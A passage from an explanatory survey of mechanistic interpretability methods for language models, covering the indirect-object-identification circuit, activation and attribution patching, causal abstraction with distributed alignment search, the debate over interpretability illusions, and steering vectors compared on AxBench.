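| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word |
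| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous token | 2 | Supply the induction heads with information about the preceding word |

Further experiments supported these labels. To test whether name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding matrix. For name movers, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

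They also used patching to find out what the S-inhibition heads communicate. They built prompts that separated which name was repeated from where it first appeared, and patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the patched signal matches the original prompt and −1 if it is reversed. An unrelated name counts as 0. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the experiment gave −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads therefore relied more on where "John" first appeared than on the name itself.

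### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name prompts, left the MLPs intact, and measured the average logit difference, F. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and M∖K and C∖K are what remains of each after removing a set of heads K.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

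A circuit is complete if it and the full model behave similarly after the same heads are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads inside the circuit. This gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed the test when a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

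A circuit is minimal if, for every head v in it, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v after removing K changes F substantially. Wang and colleagues found such a set for every head, although for some heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness was the weakest of these tests. A naive circuit without the backup and negative name movers matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. Removing random sets or whole classes of components showed that the naive circuit was less complete, though the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's performance and still omit components that the model would use under other conditions.

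The circuit also covers only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Their contribution is still unexplained.

The circuit detects repeated names, which suggested that a second mention of "Mary" would make the model fail. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

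### How the corruption and the metric change the answer

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of this circuit ordinary denoising recovers under different setups. They corrupted the second "John" either by swapping it for "Mary" or by adding random Gaussian noise to its embedding, the method Meng and colleagues used to trace facts. They counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table leaves out three duplicate token and induction heads with less distinct attention patterns.

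| Corruption and metric | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Duplicate token (of 2) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap, probability | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every combination missed at least two name movers, the heads that write the answer, because of which word Zhang and Nanda had corrupted. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant found all three name movers. A patch can only trace information that differs between the two prompts, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several kinds of corrupted prompt. For example, reversing the order in which the names first appear tests for something different from replacing them with new names.

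The two kinds of corruption also led to different conclusions about factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, at two to five times the height of the peak from swapping tokens. Noise may exaggerate such effects because it puts the model in a state that never arose in training. On clean IOI prompts, name movers gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. With noise, they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. After a swap, they kept their usual pattern with the names reversed. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a score of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend swapping tokens wherever possible.

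In "Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models", Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability as the metric because it cannot fall below zero. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detecting a head that lowered the probability was about −0.027. One negative name mover scored −0.022 and was missed, although it showed up clearly when measured by logit difference.

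Logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery. In the invented example above, a patch that makes "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely moves the logit difference from −2 to 0 and scores (0 + 2) / 6 = 0.33, even if it carries no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately can expose this.

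### Estimating every patch from gradients

Patching one component at a time is slow. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes, which store the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. Cirillo and colleagues give the formula as

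ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

where M is the metric, f(x) is the component's activation in the run that the experimenter wants to edit, and f(x̃) is its activation on the other prompt. The gradient ∂M/∂f(x) measures how much M responds to a tiny change in the activation. The formula assumes that M keeps responding at the same rate all the way to the new value.

In the maximum network, attribution patching works for D but fails for B. In this example, the run on (3, 5), which outputs 5, receives activations from the run on (8, 2). For D, the gradient is 1 and the activation changes from 5 to 2, so the estimated change in output is 1 × (2 − 5) = −3. The real patch lowers the output from 5 to 2, as predicted. For B, the activation changes from 2 to 0, but the gradient is 0 because small changes to B leave F shut, so the estimate is 0. The real patch is equivalent to zero ablation of B, which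 opens F and raises the output to 8.

One remedy is to average the gradient over many points between the two values. As B falls from 2 to 0, the output stays constant until B drops below 0.03, where the slope becomes −100. The average slope is −1.5, and −1.5 × (0 − 2) = 3, the correct answer. But a coarse set of points could miss the short range where the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a related refinement that integrates gradients to find more faithful circuits. It builds on edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components instead of the components.

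OR-like pairs cause a similar error. If A and B are both active and either is enough to produce the output, a small change to just one of them has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient estimates therefore miss all of an OR gate's connections under noising and all of an AND gate's under denoising. Running real patches on the components with the highest estimates removes false positives but does not recover components whose estimate was zero.

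### How well the methods recover circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit through many manual experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search. Its algorithm starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, keeps the important ones, then repeats this for the components they come from. Other methods use gradients to rank connections or learn a mask that selects which ones to keep.

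*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares such methods. In its circuit localization track, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area under the curve, so no one has to choose a single size in advance. Developers can try out methods on a public test set, but the official results come from a private one.

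*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark: combining the results of several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Their success suggests that the rankings from any single method contain considerable noise.

A higher faithfulness score does not necessarily mean a fuller explanation. If either half of an OR-like pair is enough to produce the behavior, adding the second half does not raise the score. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for circuits using noising and denoising together. They tested three search methods in GPT-2 small on IOI, year comparison and grammatical agreement, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

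Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, so the combined search had captured more of what the model relied on. It also gave more consistent results when repeated. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections found by the automated patching search, two noising-only circuits differed in about 127 more connections, on average, than two combined ones. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, which Chen and colleagues concede makes it hard to show a direct advantage.

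Their results for IOI help explain why Wang and colleagues' circuit was so hard to complete. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as interchangeable name-moving heads, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

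## Testing whether a subspace carries a named variable

Activation patching can show that a component contributes to the difference in a network's output between two prompts. Researchers often want to claim something more specific, such as that a group of neurons stores whether one number exceeds another. To test this, they write down the algorithm they think the network follows and work out what it would output if the stored value changed. Then they make the corresponding patch in the network and check whether its output matches. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, a field that otherwise risks producing "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internals.

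### An algorithm and its predictions

For the maximum network, CS 221M proposes an algorithm with one intermediate variable that records whether x exceeds y. The algorithm returns x if so and y if not. The researcher also has to specify which part of the network stores the variable. This pairing is called an alignment, and here the variable is aligned with switches A and B together.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher copies the aligned part from the source run into the base run, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. Let the source be (8, 2) and the base (3, 5). In the source, "x exceeds y" is true, so after the swap the algorithm returns the base's x, which is 3. In the network, the swap sets A = 6 and B = 0, so E = ReLU(5 − 600) = 0, F = ReLU(3 − 0) = 3, and the output is 3, matching the algorithm. Since 3 is the wrong answer to the original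 task, just damaging the network would be unlikely to produce it.

Neither switch alone stores the variable. Copying only A leaves B at 2, which shuts both paths and gives 0. Copying only B leaves both paths open and gives 8.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Over all pairs of allowed inputs, copying A and B together scores 100%. An IIA means little without a baseline, because an alignment that swaps nothing already scores 50%. In half of the pairs, the base and the source have the same value of "x exceeds y", so the algorithm predicts no change. Copying A alone scores about 50.5%, barely above this baseline.

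Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the ideal case as an equation that must hold for every input x and every intervention I:

τ(network with I, run on x) = algorithm with τ(I), run on τ(x)

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then editing the algorithm.

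Interchange interventions can distinguish between algorithms that give the same output on every input. The larger of two numbers x and y also equals (s + |d|) / 2, where s = x + y and d = x − y, so an algorithm that computes s and d always gives the right answer. If A and B store d, then copying their values from the run on (8, 2), where d = 6, into the run on (3, 5), where s = 8, should give (8 + 6) / 2 = 7. The network gives 3, so this algorithm fails under this alignment.

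### Learning which directions to swap

Copying whole neurons only works if each variable has neurons to itself. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this assumption can hide a variable. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. If H₁ stored p, copying it from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) would change the output to "true". The output stays "false", because H₁ is 0.60 in the source and H₂ is 0.94 in the base, which add up to only 1.54. The activations' component along the direction r = (0.94, 0.34) is exactly p. Copying that component changes the base's activations to (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the output becomes "true".

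For one direction r of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h(base) + r(r·h(source) − r·h(base))

For a larger subspace, a matrix R rotates the activations into new coordinates, the experimenter swaps some of these, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back:

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R·h(base) + m ∘ R·h(source)]

where m has a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns R by gradient descent. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, and training minimises

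Σ Loss(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap)

over many pairs of base and source inputs. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the answer that the algorithm predicts. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm uses two variables, each recording whether one of the pairs matches. DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that reached 100% IIA, while the best group of whole neurons in a brute-force search reached 60%. IIA for an algorithm that instead stored the identity of the first object never exceeded 55%.

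The second test used BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second also reached 100% IIA. But a second rotation inside the subspace for implication isolated the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace therefore seems to store both words, and swapping both also swaps the relation between them. The same check scored about 51% in the pair-matching network, so that network had computed whether the objects matched, which a perfect IIA alone could not have shown.

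### How Alpaca compares prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions a variable needs. It replaces the ones and zeros in m with adjustable weights:

m(k) = sigmoid((k − b₁) / β) · sigmoid((b₂ − k) / β)

where k numbers the rotated coordinates and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 elsewhere. Training moves the boundaries and gradually shrinks β, which sharpens them.

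Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to say "Yes" if an amount lay between two prices and "No" otherwise. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the answer is "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly.

| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount exceeds the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
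| That, and whether the amount is below the upper price | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The price range as a whole | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base amount is $0.50, for which the answer is "No", and the source amount is $3.50, with the same price range for both. The swap makes "exceeds the lower price" true. Since $0.50 is also below the upper price, the first algorithm predicts "Yes", and Alpaca's output usually matched such predictions. The best IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces the model's state with a better one.

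These scores are the highest across seven layers and many token positions, and come from the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat inflated for every algorithm. The pattern across layers is further evidence. For the two successful algorithms, high scores clustered around layer 10 shortly after the amount, and in later layers at the last token. The other two had moderate scores everywhere. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

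The alignments also transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one on the range $5.49 to $8.49, where its IIA was 0.94, and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where its IIA was 0.95. Alignments for the two-variable algorithm still reached 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

The control was a model with the same architecture but random weights, which could not do the task. Boundless DAS still found alignments in it with an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as the 0.66 from always predicting the most common answer. These alignments scored 0 in every transfer test. Transfer is therefore much stronger evidence for Alpaca's variables than the IIA on the original prompts.

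### Several algorithms can pass

More than one algorithm can reach 100% IIA on the same network. The sum-and-difference algorithm failed on the maximum network when d was aligned with A and B alone, but it succeeds if a rotation separates C − D from C + D, so that d can be aligned with A, B and C − D, and s with C + D. For example, moving d from (8, 2) into (3, 5) sets A = 6 and B = 0, changes C − D to 6 and leaves C + D at 8. This makes C = 7 and D = 1, and the output is 7, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of allowed inputs.

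"Does x exceed y?" and "half the sum plus half the absolute difference" therefore both describe this network perfectly under some rotation, although no part of the network adds x and y. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues more generally that many algorithms can align with the same network. It calls this approach "what-then-where", because researchers choose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that 100% IIA would identify a correct causal structure in Alpaca, but perhaps not the only one.

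If researchers tested only whole neurons, they would rule out the second algorithm here, but they would also miss p in the rotated network. They can at least compare rival algorithms, as in the Alpaca study, and look for simpler variables inside a subspace, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT.

### When a swap opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace can pass the test even though the network does not use it. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

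h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

The next swap is along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which points halfway between the disconnected and dormant units. With base x = 1 and source x = 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The swap produced this output without changing h₃. It used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which put the network in a state that no real input produces.

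Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen often in the MLPs of transformers. In GPT-2 small, a layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers. If the stream carries a variable past the MLP, the neurons will usually vary with it, including along these dimensions. Other directions in the MLP can write almost anything to the stream, even if they normally don't, and DAS can combine one of these with a direction that tracks the variable but has no effect.

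They tested this on the IOI task. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second, which the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP, for which earlier work had found no significant role, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later components do not read, which for the residual stream meant the part not read by the name movers' queries.

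| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its ignored part was removed, while the residual stream direction kept most of its effect. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

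### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid directions that later layers ignore, since a network's activations will normally vary along some of those directions.

They support this with the three-unit network, where even h₃, the unit that carries the signal, fails the test. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

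This calculation leaves the remainder with a length below 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along that direction gives the full 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the misleading direction v has the same rescaled remainder, so it passes too. With a single output, the output depends on only one direction, and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. The three-unit network therefore does not settle whether the test works in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

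Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their example. In suitably rotated coordinates for the hidden layer, v becomes the direction that carries the signal, and the other two coordinates become the disconnected and dormant pair. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would require mixing the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Whether the MLP direction is an illusion therefore depends partly on whether the boundaries between components are meaningful. The direction could also belong to a pair of real pathways that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating heads.

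Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find the variable, so in their view DAS gave no false result. They point out that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components contributing to the same signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer.

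Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it may not work for any other fact. This criticism does not apply to the IOI results, whose tests used new names, objects and sentence templates.

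Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got similar results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. In layer 8, IIA rose from about 11% in the incoming stream to 48% in the attention output and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. No single head in that layer scored above 0%, so the heads seem to provide the information jointly.

The two groups therefore agree on where DAS found the variable. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, because all information at a token position must pass through it and an earlier component cannot bypass the swap. They also recommend testing more than the effect on the final output. The replication supports the choice of location but does not provide a general test for every component, and Wu and colleagues do not think basing such a test on ignored directions is justified.

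### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but causal abstraction does not require one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method in terms of any invertible function that turns an activation into separate variables. A nonlinear function could find variables that a rotation would miss.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is uninformative without limits on this function. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs, some function aligns the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that the layer's activations can produce every possible output. The first lets the function identify the input from the activations, like a lookup table,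 and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The second lets it map the variables, after a swap, to an activation that produces the predicted answer. A perfect alignment can therefore come from computation in the function rather than in the network.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. With nonlinear functions, networks with random weights reached over 80% IIA on the pair-matching task. On the IOI task, randomly initialised language models reached 100%, as did the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. In trained models, the variables were easiest to find in the first layer when using rotations, but that layer no longer stood out when using nonlinear functions.

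Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, and the failed transfer tests on the random version of Alpaca's architecture show that a linear search can be checked. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. A linear map may miss those concepts, while a more flexible map may fit structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between accuracy and simplicity without an assumption about how networks encode information. They did find that simpler functions were enough for a perfect IIA as training progressed, so one possible guide is how complex a map has to be for a trained network compared with a random one.

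The causal variable localization track of *MIB* lets researchers compare maps under common conditions. They submit a location in the model, a featurizer that turns the activations there into features, and a list of the features they think carry a given variable. The benchmark swaps those features between inputs and measures whether the model's behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts. In the benchmark's own comparison, DAS, which is trained on the named variable, performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to describe each activation using a few active features, did no better than ordinary neurons.

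*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that later entries to this track improved substantially by using nonlinear functions or multi-layer perceptrons during training. This could mean that the models store some variables nonlinearly. But Sutter and colleagues obtained high scores from nonlinear maps on models that had learned nothing, so the gains would be stronger evidence of nonlinear storage if the same methods failed on randomly initialised models.

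## Adding a direction to steer behaviour

An interchange intervention needs a source run to supply the new value. Steering does without one. The researcher works out a vector in advance and adds it to the activations on whatever prompt comes next:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to the activation h, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α reverses the direction. Adding the same αv at every position is equivalent to changing a bias term in the weights. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, this is evidence that movement along v is sufficient for the change, but not that it is necessary.

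### Ways to find the vector

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and groups the methods into three families. Researchers can compare activations on contrasting inputs, optimise activations to produce a wanted output, or learn features without labels and pick one that fits the concept.

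The simplest contrast uses two prompts. In Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, the vector is the model's activation on "Love" minus its activation on "Hate". Adding this vector to the model's activations shifts the sentiment of the text it generates. But the two words differ in many ways besides sentiment, and with a single pair those differences also end up in the vector.

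Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages over many pairs so that irrelevant differences tend to cancel:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for pair i with and without the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for impatience. A question offers $10 now or $100 after a week, labelled A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher records the residual stream at that letter in both copies and subtracts. The impatient answer has to be A in some questions and B in others, or the vector would also encode the difference between the letters.

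To build a function vector (Todd et al., 2024), researchers run a model on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. They average the output of each selected attention head over these prompts, then sum the averages. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

A sparse autoencoder supplies many candidate vectors at once. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

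z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here x is an activation, z holds the features and has far more entries than x, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, σ keeps every entry that reaches a learned threshold and sets the rest to 0. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

so λ is the price of using one more feature. The hope is that each feature will match a single concept, even where superposition makes neurons respond to several. Each row of W_dec is the direction that one feature writes, and researchers can use it as a steering vector.

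Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp the feature instead. They set its activation to a fixed value α, decode, and add back whatever part of x the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, the result is

x′ = x + (α − z_f)·w_f

where z_f is the feature's normal activation and w_f is its row of W_dec. Clamping is therefore also an addition, but its strength depends on the input. If the feature was already at 30, clamping it to 100 adds 70·w_f.

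Finally, gradient descent can find an edit that produces the wanted text. Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), one of a family of methods called ReFT, learns the matrices R and W and the vector b in

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R extracts a few coordinates of h, Wh + b gives new values for them, and Rᵀ maps the change back. This resembles the swap in distributed alignment search, except that the new values come from a trained function instead of a source run. A successful trained edit is therefore weaker evidence about the original model. Braun describes work from 2022 in which Subramani and colleagues trained vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly, but this is little evidence that GPT-2 had a direction reserved for each sentence.

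### A steering vector from four activations

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and an experimenter has two pairs of prompts.

| | With the behaviour | Without the behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 0) | (2, 4) | (3, −4) |
| Mean | (4.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (3, 0) |

The steering vector is v = (3, 0). The behaviour raises the first coordinate in both pairs, but it shifts the second in opposite directions, so those shifts cancel. For a new activation h = (1, 3), adding v with a strength of 1 gives (4, 3), and a strength of −1 gives (−2, 3). A strength of 5 gives (16, 3), although the first coordinate never exceeded 5 in the data.

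### Layer, position and strength

Adding a steering vector usually works best at the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues found this for Llama 2 chat models, and also found that a vector loses most of its effect when added far from the layer it came from. Braun uses layer 13 of 32, following earlier work.

CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, which leaves the model's processing of the prompt unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen edit all positions, including those of the prompt, which can change how the model processes the request.

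Stronger steering can make a concept more prominent in a model's responses, but it can also make the model worse at other tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked models to follow ordinary instructions while steering them towards an unrelated concept. With every method they used, the responses followed the instructions less closely as the strength increased. The concept became steadily more prominent when they steered in later layers, but in earlier layers its prominence rose and then fell. The harm can be small at moderate strengths. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering with multipliers of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a few percentage points.

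Reporting the best score from many strengths would inflate the result, so Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

### Controls for a causal claim

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change a model's output. To measure how much of the change comes from the vector's size alone, researchers can add random vectors of the same length as αv at the same layer and positions. Random directions served as a similar control in amnesic probing.

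Another check is to subtract v instead of adding it. If v carries a behaviour, subtracting it should make the behaviour weaker, whereas general damage should look much the same in both directions. Braun measures the average logit difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the answer that does not, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fits a straight line and uses its slope as the score. For example, if the logit difference is −2, 0 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. If the vector only damages the model and the values are −1, 0 and −1, the slope is 0.

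Vectors also have to be tested on new prompts, because a vector that works only on the questions that produced it may have picked up their wording. In a 2024 study that Braun builds on, Tan and colleagues added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the test prompts, and the vectors consistently had less effect. They generalised best when the model already tended to show the behaviour.

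### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wehner and colleagues conclude from their survey that editing representations tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. But they reviewed papers that used different tasks and measures, and they call for benchmarks that would allow thorough comparisons. *AxBench* is such a benchmark, and its results suggest that prompting and fine-tuning work better than editing representations.

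Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from published labels of autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses served as the contrast. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. Wu and colleagues then steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. Another language model gave every response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

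score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing in the concept if the output then ignores the instruction.

The benchmark also measures how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. The score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

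| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
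| Linear probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Steering vector trained on the responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues introduce ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It was the only single-direction method whose performance came close to that of fine-tuning. Scores also depended on the layer. In the larger model, the difference-in-means method scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

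Good detection did not lead to good steering. The probe direction was among the best detectors, but its steering score was less than half that of the difference in means. Replacing each autoencoder feature with the one that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

For example, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, and unrelated noise adds the same amount n to both coordinates. The activation is (n, n) without the concept and (1 + n, n) with it. The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly because the noise cancels. But the concept only moves activations along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept never does. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly argue, citing earlier work on brain imaging, that an autoencoder's encoder directions are suited to detecting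 features, so its decoder directions are the better guide to how the model represents them.

### Choosing better autoencoder features

The low autoencoder score in *AxBench* could be due to poor labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically generated labels they used often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this possibility by using data that people had already tagged to label the features.

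They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in other posts. They also required the feature to directly influence the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

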